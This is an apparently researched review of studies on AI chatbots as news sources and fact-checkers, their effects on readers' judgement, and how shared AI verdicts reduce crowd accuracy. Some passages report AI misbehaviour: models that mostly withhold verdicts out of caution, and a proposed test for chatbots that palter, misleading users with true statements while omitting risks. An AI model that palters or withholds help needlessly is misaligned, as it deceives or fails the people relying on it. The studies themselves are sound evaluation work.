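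The latest large audit covering a broader set of news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers, including sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The EBU reported some improvement since an earlier BBC test.

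The 45% is much higher than the rate of serious factual errors because it also counts faults such as bad sourcing. The graders also had an interest in the result, since AI answers compete with their own news. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the figures in July 2026, when it called for rules to hold AI companies accountable for the accuracy of their news. By then the companies had replaced many of the models the figures were based on.

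Auditors can check answers about news against the facts, once those are known. Fringe science is harder to check because it often starts from real findings and draws conclusions that they don't support. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) began after Grok cited Frank Salter, a writer popular on the far right, as a valid reference in a conversation on X. Salter takes accepted ideas about how evolution favours helping relatives and extends them to whole ethnic groups to argue against migration. Evolutionary biologists reject this extension because people within an ethnic group differ genetically about as much as people from different groups.

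Scarso and colleagues asked versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate the scientific credibility of such a claim from 0 to 100. In November 2025, the fast versions of Grok, which answer most users on X, gave it 70 to 75, while versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini gave it 15 to 45. All of them rated a basic statement about evolution near 100 and a discredited one near 0, so a user who tested Grok only on textbook biology would not have noticed the problem.

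The ratings also changed without notice. In October 2025, Grok's website rated the claim anywhere from 10 to 92. Two weeks later it consistently gave 70 to 75, although xAI had not announced a new version. By February 2026, the website usually answered 0 with no explanation, while the same model still gave 75 when software developers used it directly. The study covers only one pseudoscientific claim, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, but in this case a track record would have become outdated within weeks.

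### What has improved

Chatbots now seem to handle well-known propaganda better than a page of search results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines on 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. For each story they asked one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article that an AI system drafted and Abu-Fadel edited, reports that chatbots completely failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. Search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%, by returning a first page on which every relevant link repeated the falsehood.

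The comparison may favor the chatbots slightly, because one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex. The AI summaries above search results also did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed on most of those they covered. The quality of these summaries matters because many people see them without choosing to. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers still offered useful context.

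Some of the chatbots' answers were what a careful reader would want. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, told NPR that chatbots had found him a debunking that existed only in Turkish. Someone searching only in English would have faced a data void.

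But NewsGuard had already investigated these stories. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers tend to pick more prominent stories, so their articles may not explain the whole gap.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) came closer to isolating the effect. From February 2026 it put questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before it published each fact-check, and again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors. For example, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real. After publication, every model that had been wrong about the window answered correctly, and in other cases the models cited Full Fact's own article. A citation is fairly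 direct evidence of where a correction came from, although other news outlets may have covered the same stories in the meantime.

Full Fact does not say how many answers it checked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its public website debunked the same claims when Google tried them. OpenAI made a similar complaint. Some answers were still wrong after the corrections. Two Gemini models still described a fake picture of the Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

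A good answer about a new rumour thus often depends on a person having investigated it first, and in many languages few people do. NPR mentions a study in *Nature* that found models described China's government more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The same pattern held in other countries with little press freedom. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language doesn't need to plant false pages for chatbots to find, because it already decides what genuine publishers can print.

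## What AI fact-checks do to a reader's judgement

An AI system can catch most false claims and still not help the people who read its verdicts. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found this with an early version of ChatGPT, which ran on the now obsolete GPT-3.5. In the study, 2,159 Americans saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, and some saw fact-checks by people.

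ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines. It called three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong.

Seeing these ChatGPT fact-checks lowered people's discernment by 4.5 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance, while human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's correct verdicts made no clear difference to what people believed. But belief in the true headlines it wrongly labelled false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the false headlines it gave an uncertain verdict on rose by 9. The 9-point rise is based on only two headlines, but it is plausible, because a reader who learns that a chatbot has no information on whether something happened may conclude that it could well have happened.

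The human fact-checks helped mainly by getting people to believe more of the true headlines, which ChatGPT could rarely confirm. The experiment shows that a fact-checker who mostly catches falsehoods is less useful than one who also confirms true news, because people already reject false news more reliably than they accept true news. It isn't evidence that readers ignore a verdict because it comes from AI.

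### What newer chatbots do to beliefs

Newer chatbots change beliefs much more. For two experiments with a total of 705 Americans, He and colleagues built two fact-checking bots on GPT 5.1 with live web search, one with left-leaning sources and one with right-leaning sources. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a bot about each headline, and then rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both bots, and in the second they chose one.

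| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts now helped readers judge both true and false headlines. But when a bot wrongly called a true headline false, readers' trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, whereas DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT's unsure answers had raised it. Perhaps the results differed because these bots began every answer with a one-word verdict.

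Nobody in these experiments rated the headlines twice without using a bot, and participants may have felt they were supposed to change their minds. But that can't explain why trust moved in opposite directions after right and wrong verdicts. In the separate experiment with Grok and Perplexity, which did have a comparison group, the fact-checks also made beliefs more accurate.

### When it pays to follow an AI fact-check

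Suppose a reader judges a share *h* of claims correctly on her own, and an AI fact-checker judges a share *a* correctly. When they disagree, she switches to the AI's verdict a share *f* of the time. Her accuracy after reading the fact-checks is then

*h* + *f* × (*a* − *h*)

This holds even if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If she gets 70 of 100 claims right and the AI gets 90, the claims only the AI gets right must outnumber the claims only she gets right by 20. The table shows her accuracy if she starts at 70%.

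| AI's accuracy | She follows it in 25% of disagreements | In 50% | In all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| 80% | 72.5% | 75% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% | 50% |

Whether the AI makes a reader more or less accurate depends only on whether it is a better judge than she is. The more she follows it, the larger the effect. The same fact-checker can help one reader and harm another. An AI system that correctly judges 80% of claims about medicines would help the woman with the painkiller, but a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time would become less accurate if she followed it as readily.

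Readers can do better than the formula predicts if they resist wrong verdicts more than right ones. In He and colleagues' experiments, wrong verdicts moved trust two thirds to four fifths as far as correct ones did, adding together the changes for true and false headlines. If a reader follows wrong verdicts four fifths as often as right ones, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's, the AI helps her once it is right more than about 65% of the time, instead of 70%. This advantage is small, so she still depends mostly on the AI's accuracy.

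An AI that often declines to answer helps less. If its verdicts are right 90% of the time but cover only half the claims, and the reader follows it in half of their disagreements, she gains 5 points instead of 10. This assumes she draws no false conclusions when the AI gives no verdict, but readers apparently did when GPT-3.5 gave unsure answers.

### How accurate AI fact-checks are

The largest test of AI on political claims used models that have all since been replaced by newer ones. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models rate more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already checked, using PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0, Meta's Llama 3.2, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

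Without help, the standard models had macro F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Macro F1 combines how often a model misses a rating with how often it wrongly applies it, averaged across the six ratings. Models that reason before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but it didn't help the Gemini models, which almost never cited a source. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database, the best score rose to 0.90.

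DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. But every summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims the six summaries that the database returned included the one for the right article. A model could therefore score well by finding that summary and copying the verdict. GPT-4o with web search got some of the same help, since it linked to PolitiFact's own article for 46% of the claims. The test is good evidence that AI systems can pass on a fact-check that somebody has already written, but weak evidence about how they would do with good material that didn't include the answer.

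The low scores without help are also a little misleading, because a model that rated a "False" claim "Mostly False" got no credit. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* advises everyday users to be cautious about using chatbots to verify political claims. This may still be good advice, but the results from these 15 models are no longer a good reason to follow it.

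Later models do much better on news questions, although answering these is easier than choosing among six ratings. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) collected 12,600 answers about emerging news over 14 days and found an average accuracy of 88.1%. Gemini 3 Flash made a mistake about once in 22 questions and GPT-5 about once in seven. *NewsBench* (2026) put 3,135 news prompts to Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, with 91.1% of its answers passing a factual check. Claude cited the best sources on average but was less accurate, so a reader who chose a chatbot by the quality of its sources would not have chosen the most accurate one.

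Accuracy also depends on how hard the evidence is to find. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), leading models from six companies all did worse when the evidence they needed was buried. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 77.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85.2% to 67.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by only four points.

Some leading models now err mostly by being too cautious. *LiveFact* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 fake claims along with evidence that contradicted them. The model called a fake claim real in only three cases, or 0.22%, and most of its errors were failures to give a definite verdict. Withholding a verdict is much better than repeating a falsehood, but it gives little help to a reader who asked because she was unsure.

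Breaking news is harder for AI to check because there may be no fact-check to find. Full Fact's 2026 trial tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, all of which now have newer versions. Of the 39 errors it listed, 33 came before Full Fact had published its fact-check. By a count of that list, 27 of the 33 involved pictures or videos, such as a video-game clip that ChatGPT took for real missile defences. Grok was wrong in 23 of the 33 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven.

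These figures may make the models look worse at judging pictures than they are. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the pictures and videos themselves, and a model that can't open a link may be guessing what the post shows. But many people would also send a chatbot a link, and they would be better off if it told them it couldn't open the post.

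During the war that began with the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, X users asked Grok whether wartime pictures were real, and it sometimes cited human fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reports that Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, 147 times on the first day of the war, up from three the day before. By the ceasefire in April, it had mentioned Factnameh 560 times, in 17 languages. The report also cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. Some chatbots may therefore be missing fact-checks that already exist.

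### Chatbots compared with web search

Most people who stopped asking chatbots would probably search the web instead, so it matters which of the two leaves them better informed. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial comparing them, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the trial, 1,147 people in Britain rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated all the statements again.

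People who used chatbots and people who used search both came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones on the topics they had researched. Research widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26 on the study's scale of effects, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. The result was similar for all three families of models. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

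This result is encouraging for chatbots, but it doesn't establish that they are equivalent to search. The plausible range for the difference ran from 0.09 in favour of search to 0.13 in favour of chatbots, and the researchers had decided in advance to call a difference negligible only if it was below 0.05, so either method could still be noticeably better. Search is also not a very high standard. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which asking people to check claims online sometimes made them more likely to believe false ones.

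Luettgau and colleagues then tried to make the chatbot misleading. With another 1,711 people, they compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions told to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. People's factual beliefs improved about equally with all three. This is surprising because other experiments found that AI can change opinions substantially in a single conversation. Perhaps people who had set out to research a topic were harder to mislead than people who had agreed to hear a case. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also found a smaller effect than those single-conversation experiments might suggest.

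The comparison might come out differently today. The chatbots in the trial are out of date, and their successors are probably more accurate. Many people who search the web also now see an AI summary before any links, so choosing between a chatbot and web search may mean choosing between two AI sources.

How an AI system presents its evidence can matter as much as whether people use it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied people judging whether an AI tool had extracted the right facts from documents (*To Believe or Not To Believe*). Some saw the full document, others the relevant passages, and others an explanation written by AI. People who saw the passages judged about as well as those with the full document, and faster. The explanations also saved time, but they made people trust the tool too much and miss more of its errors. The woman with the painkiller would probably do better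 with a chatbot that quotes the warning from her tablet's leaflet than with one that explains at length why its answer is right.

### What remains when the AI is gone

An AI fact-checker could make people more accurate while they use it but leave their own judgement unchanged, or make it worse. Worse judgement would matter even to someone who can always consult the AI. In the earlier example, the reader was right 70% of the time on her own, and following a 90% accurate AI in half of their disagreements raised her accuracy to 80%. If her own accuracy fell to 60%, following the same AI equally often would raise it to only 75%.

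Rani and colleagues looked for such a decline over a month. In each of three sessions, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new headlines alone. Talking to GPT-4o raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but their accuracy on the new headlines was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They became much worse at spotting fakes, while their judgement of real news hardly changed.

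The study is too weak to show that AI erodes people's judgement. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the AI that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. The larger drop may therefore reflect tiredness or a habit of leaning on the AI that wore off between sessions. No group did the same tasks without AI, so boredom with the study could also explain the decline. Before the study, the researchers had also removed every item that GPT-4o got wrong, which gave participants little reason to stay alert.

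Churina and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with comparison groups, on 961 Americans. They tested Althea, a fact-checking system they had built on an open OpenAI model. One group saw Althea's verdict on each claim along with the sources, and another explored the evidence with Althea's help. A third group checked claims online without Althea, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, the participants who returned judged five new claims without Althea.

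| Group | Correct in the first session | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Saw Althea's verdicts | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Explored evidence with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |

Althea helped people a great deal while they were using it but didn't teach them to check claims. It didn't clearly make them worse either, since the small differences between the first three groups could be due to chance. What people learned about particular claims also mostly faded. Right after seeing Althea's verdicts, they were 27 points more accurate than those who had read unrelated news, but ten days later they were only 8 points ahead on the same claims.

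The people who did their own searches seem to have learned something lasting. Research on learning gives some reason to expect this, since people tend to remember better what they have worked out themselves. But Churina and colleagues recruited this group later than the others, and only 46% of it came back, compared with 67–75% in the other groups. If those who didn't return would have averaged 48%, the whole group would have averaged about 61%, the same as the returning news readers. Some may also have looked up the new claims, as they had the first time.

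An AI fact-checker might teach people by asking questions instead of giving answers. In Rani and colleagues' study, people whose conversations included more guiding questions did worse while the AI was helping and better afterwards. This was only a correlation, and one of many the researchers examined. Churina and colleagues tested a similar idea in a randomized experiment. People assigned to explore the evidence themselves with Althea's help did no better later than people who simply read its verdicts. The single session may have been too short, since few people would learn a skill in 15 minutes.

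### Finnveden's test for misleading AI

An AI system can also damage people's judgement of a particular subject without making them worse at checking claims in general. In a 2024 Forethought essay on AI and public judgement, Lukas Finnveden proposes that independent evaluators test for this by having people talk to an AI system about a topic, then asking them questions about related matters. If people do systematically worse than they would have without the conversation, the AI may be misleading them.

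Suppose the evaluators ask a few hundred people to discuss a painkiller with a chatbot run by the drug's manufacturer. The chatbot correctly describes how well the drug works and how many people take it safely, but never mentions the risk to the kidneys. The evaluators then ask which patients should avoid the drug, which symptoms call for a doctor and whether a different painkiller would be safer. If people who talked to the chatbot do worse on these questions than people who didn't, the chatbot has misled them with true statements. This is called paltering, and the test would detect it even though checks of individual claims miss it.

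Finnveden's test needs a comparison group, because a low score might only mean that the questions were hard. The result depends on whether people in that group do nothing, search the web or talk to another chatbot. A mediocre chatbot might leave people better informed than doing nothing would, but worse informed than a web search would. Luettgau and colleagues' trial comes close to this test, since it measured people's beliefs about a topic before and after they researched it. But before starting their research, participants had already seen the statements they were tested on, so they could look up those points. Finnveden's test would be more revealing if people didn't know what the evaluators would ask.

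Detecting a subtle slant would also take a lot of people. If scores typically vary by about 20 percentage points from person to person, evaluators would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and more than 6,000 in each group for a one-point difference. They would also have to report results by topic, since an average can hide a slant on one subject.

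A low score wouldn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. The chatbot might have relied on bad sources, or its users might have become so confident that they stopped thinking about the questions. Evaluators could check whether the test works by including a chatbot told to mislead people using only true statements. If its users scored as well as everyone else, a good result for a commercial chatbot would mean very little.

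## What happens when a crowd relies on the same AI

An AI system can make each of its users more accurate while making them less accurate as a group, because a group often knows more than any of its members. Suppose 101 members of a patients' forum vote on whether a new herbal supplement is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. If each member is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

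The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the theorem behind this result in 1785. On average, about 61 of the 101 members vote correctly, and the majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes falls more than ten below that, which rarely happens. Chance matters more in small groups, so a majority of eleven such people would be right only 75% of the time. The theorem also shows that majority voting reduces accuracy when each member is wrong more often than right. If each member were right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 would be right about 2% of the time.

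If all 101 members vote as the same chatbot advises, and it is right 70% of the time, each member's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. But the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 70%, because the vote now counts one judgement 101 times. Researchers who tested the members one at a time would conclude that the chatbot had helped.

### Cascades without AI

The 98% depends on people voting without seeing each other's votes, but on most forums they can see them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes what happens when people judge one after another. Ann goes first and posts her opinion. If Bob's own impression differs from hers, the two cancel out, so he tosses a coin. If Ann and Bob have both posted "safe", Carol should post "safe" too, even if her own impression is that the supplement is dangerous, because their two posts together outweigh it. Since she would post "safe"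 either way, nobody learns anything from her post, and everyone after her is in the same position.

This is an *information cascade*, in which people follow earlier signals and stop revealing their own views. If each person is right 60% of the time, the forum settles on the right answer only about 63% of the time, however many people join in. So a crowd can waste nearly all of its knowledge even without AI. The chatbot would lower accuracy among members who vote in secret, but raise it from about 63% to 70% among members who read each other's posts first.

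### When people's own impressions stop counting

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, add an AI verdict that everyone sees to this kind of model. People combine evidence by adding log-odds. A source that is right a share *p* of the time has a weight of

L(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

which counts as positive if the source calls a claim true and negative if it calls the claim false. If people start out undecided, each person's total is

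± L(AI's accuracy) ± L(her own accuracy) + the evidence in earlier people's judgements

and she calls the claim true if the total is above zero.

On the patients' forum, a member's own impression has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the chatbot's verdict has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, about twice as much. If the chatbot calls the supplement safe and the first member thinks otherwise, her total is 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44, so she still posts "safe". Because she would have posted "safe" whatever she thought, her post gives the second member no new evidence, and he posts "safe" for the same reason she did. Everyone follows the chatbot, so the crowd is right 70% of the time however large it grows.

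In general, private impressions never enter the record if the AI is at least as accurate as one person, even though the whole crowd could have been far more accurate than either. Calibrated trust doesn't prevent this, since every member of the forum already knows exactly how reliable the chatbot is and uses that knowledge correctly.

People who read the forum later can easily overestimate how much evidence it contains. If ten members agree and a reader treats their judgements as independent, she will put the odds that they are right at 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If they all followed the chatbot, the odds are only 7 to 3. Each further post that follows the chatbot makes the reader more confident without adding evidence. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms show where a crowd's verdict came from.

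The forum could keep most of its knowledge by collecting votes before it shows anyone the chatbot's verdict or the running total. It could then count the chatbot's verdict as two extra votes. This would raise the majority's accuracy from 75% to 79% with eleven voters, but leave it at about 98% with 101 voters.

### Preserving right verdicts and correcting wrong ones

If people trust the AI a little less than they trust themselves, the first members still post what they think. One member can then confirm the AI's verdict for the whole crowd, but overturning it takes two in a row. Suppose the chatbot calls the supplement safe. If the first member agrees, her judgement and the chatbot's together outweigh anyone else's impression, and the rest follow. If she disagrees, the second member also decides for himself. If he too thinks the supplement is dangerous, the crowd settles on that answer. If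 he thinks it is safe, his judgement cancels hers, and the third member is in the same position as the first.

Lu and colleagues give formulas for how often such a crowd ends up right. For people who are right 60% of the time, the results are:

| How people treat the AI | Crowd is right when the AI is right | Crowd is right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least as reliable as themselves | 100% | 0% |
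| Somewhat less reliable than themselves | 79% | 47% |

Trusting the AI more preserves its correct verdicts but stops the crowd from correcting its mistakes. Which row is better depends on how often the AI is right, and the break-even point here is about 69%. For the forum's 70% chatbot, the choice makes almost no difference. With a 90% chatbot, the crowd would be right 90% of the time if everyone followed it and 76% of the time if people trusted themselves more. But if following a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as overturning a right one, the break-even point rises to about 87%.

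The results in the table depend on how reliable people think the AI is, which may differ from its actual reliability. Suppose the AI is right 55% of the time but everyone believes it is right 70% of the time. The crowd will be right 55% of the time, which is worse than if it had no AI. Trusting a strong AI too little is less harmful, because people lose some of its benefit but keep their own knowledge.

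### How real people weigh an AI verdict

Lu and colleagues compared their model with data from an earlier experiment, in which 480 groups of eleven people judged news stories. Members of each group took turns and could see the earlier judgements. A third of the groups had no AI, a third saw an AI verdict before forming an impression, and a third saw it afterwards. The AI was right about 75% of the stories, while people's first impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, so perfectly calibrated people would all have followed the AI.

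The first person in a group agreed with the AI about 65% of the time, but all eleven members agreed with it in only 4% of the groups that saw its verdict first and 12% of those that saw it later. In the groups that saw it later, the average person gave the AI about half the weight of their own impression, but about three and a half times the weight of one earlier judgement. When people saw the AI's verdict first, it counted for as much as about six earlier judgements.

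Participants differed widely around these averages. About 46% trusted their own impression much more than the AI, and about 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, enough to follow it immediately. The remaining 34% didn't fit clearly into either group. In real crowds, then, some people probably keep contributing their own views while others repeat the AI's.

The majority was right in 71% of groups when the AI was right, and in about 35% when it was wrong. By these figures, groups with the AI were right roughly 62% of the time overall, compared with about 54% for groups without it. Groups with the AI would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed it.

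That makes deference look better than it would in most crowds, because these people knew so little themselves. Even if their mistakes had been independent, a majority of eleven people who are each right 51.5% of the time would be right only about 54% of the time. Their mistakes probably weren't independent either. About a third of groups decided against the AI whether or not it was right, and different groups tended to reach the same verdict on the same stories. Some stories may have looked false to nearly everyone.

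### Whether different AI systems would help

A platform could give people verdicts from different AI systems, so that a mistake by one wouldn't reach everybody. Lu and colleagues simulated this with crowds of 60 people who were each right 70% of the time. Some trusted the AI too little and others too much. With one shared AI that was right 85% of the time, the crowd was right 85% of the time and corrected 19% of the AI's mistakes. When each person got an independent verdict from an equally accurate AI, the crowd was right 99% of the time. With AI that was right only 60% of the time, switching from shared to independent verdicts raised the crowd's accuracy from 77% to 88%.

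They also simulated calling in an expert whenever a crowd took a long time to agree. Slow agreement is a warning sign because people tend to hold out longer against a wrong verdict than a right one. But this remedy works worst where people trust AI most. In the mixed crowd with the 85% AI, so many people immediately followed the AI that only 13% of cases reached the expert, and the crowd still missed most of the AI's mistakes.

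Sixty people using AI would need 60 systems with unrelated mistakes to reach independent verdicts, and that many do not exist. If equal shares of the forum followed five independent chatbots, each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 84% of the time, well below the 98% it could have reached without AI. Matching 98% would take more than twenty such chatbots.

Existing models aren't independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models judge the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, although independent judges would almost never all fail together. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is *r*, they are worth about

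*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Here *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but shared mistakes did too, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the correct answer was nearly always among the responses for someone who could recognise it. More accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they share more of their errors.

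*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) replies that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. This matters for interpreting *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared forecasts by three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance will miss by the same amount whatever happens, so much of that correlation could come from events that nobody could have predicted. The cause hardly matters to a crowd that wants to catch mistakes, though, because models that fail together can't correct each other.

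Some useful differences between AI models remain. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small groups of AI models discuss questions ranging from estimating quantities in pictures to forecasting sports results. After discussion, groups that mixed model families were more accurate than a simple average of their members' separate answers, while groups of copies of one model gained nothing.

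If models differ, their users will see them disagree and may conclude that none can be trusted. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often advisers would disagree even under ideal conditions. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. Even a narrow majority deserves some trust. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and split 8 to 6, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

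People seem to find split advice from AI systems hard to use. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants generally became more accurate after seeing the advice of three AI systems, even when one of them disagreed. With five systems, their accuracy did not improve when the advice split three to two. A platform that offers several AI verdicts should therefore tell users what a split means.

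### Whether AI narrows the range of views

A crowd can correct an AI's mistakes only if some of its members still think differently. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because ChatGPT had suggested similar ones to different people. The effect may be small. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies found that AI makes people's work slightly more similar.

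In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) collected 70 million claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. They found that newer models in most families made a wider range of claims than older ones. But every model offered less variety than the top 40 pages of a Google search, which contained the equivalent of 3,110 equally common claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Models made a wider range of claims when they could look things up, and larger models made a narrower range than smaller ones. When asked in English about other countries, models tended to repeat claims from English Wikipedia rather than from the local-language version.

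More variety isn't always better. A source could add variety by adding false claims, and Wright and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. A reader who wants to know whether two medicines interact needs one right answer. Variety matters more when nobody is sure of the answer, or when the common view might be wrong.

Research is one such area, and the evidence there is more encouraging. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the task to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, 20 times each. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run. Their estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

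Claude Code normally concluded in 10% of runs that immigration reduces support. When Alizadeh and colleagues told it to look for results that supported this hypothesis, the share rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. A reader who saw only the conclusions would have thought that many separate analyses agreed.

It is less clear whether AI has changed what people in general believe. Spiro looked for signs that AI had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, and found none that the events themselves couldn't explain. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after January 2023, only a few months after ChatGPT's launch. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason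 to copy them.

Any narrowing could become worse over time if AI systems learn from people whose views they have already shaped. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a model where people repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of their contacts and of an AI, which learns from what people currently believe. If the AI updates too quickly, it mostly feeds the majority's views back to everyone. No choice of training data then reliably makes people better informed across different societies, although some choices do if the AI updates slowly.

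In the same model, AI systems that each learn from people who know a particular subject or place always improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject. With separate systems, for instance, mistakes about medicines can't spread as easily to beliefs about local history. But the model leaves out new evidence. Each person learns one thing at the start and afterwards hears only other people's opinions and the AI's, whereas in a real forum, members who took the supplement and fell ill would eventually report it.

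An experiment by Hodel and West (2025), *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, supports the same conclusion using real but very small language models. They divided a fixed amount of text among one, two, four or sixteen models and repeatedly retrained each group on its own collective output. A single model predicted real text best for the first few rounds because it had the most text to learn from. Over ten rounds, the group of four did best, and having several models still helped when a tenth of the training text in each round was original human writing. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, and their makers can choose what to train on, so the best number of models could be very different for them.

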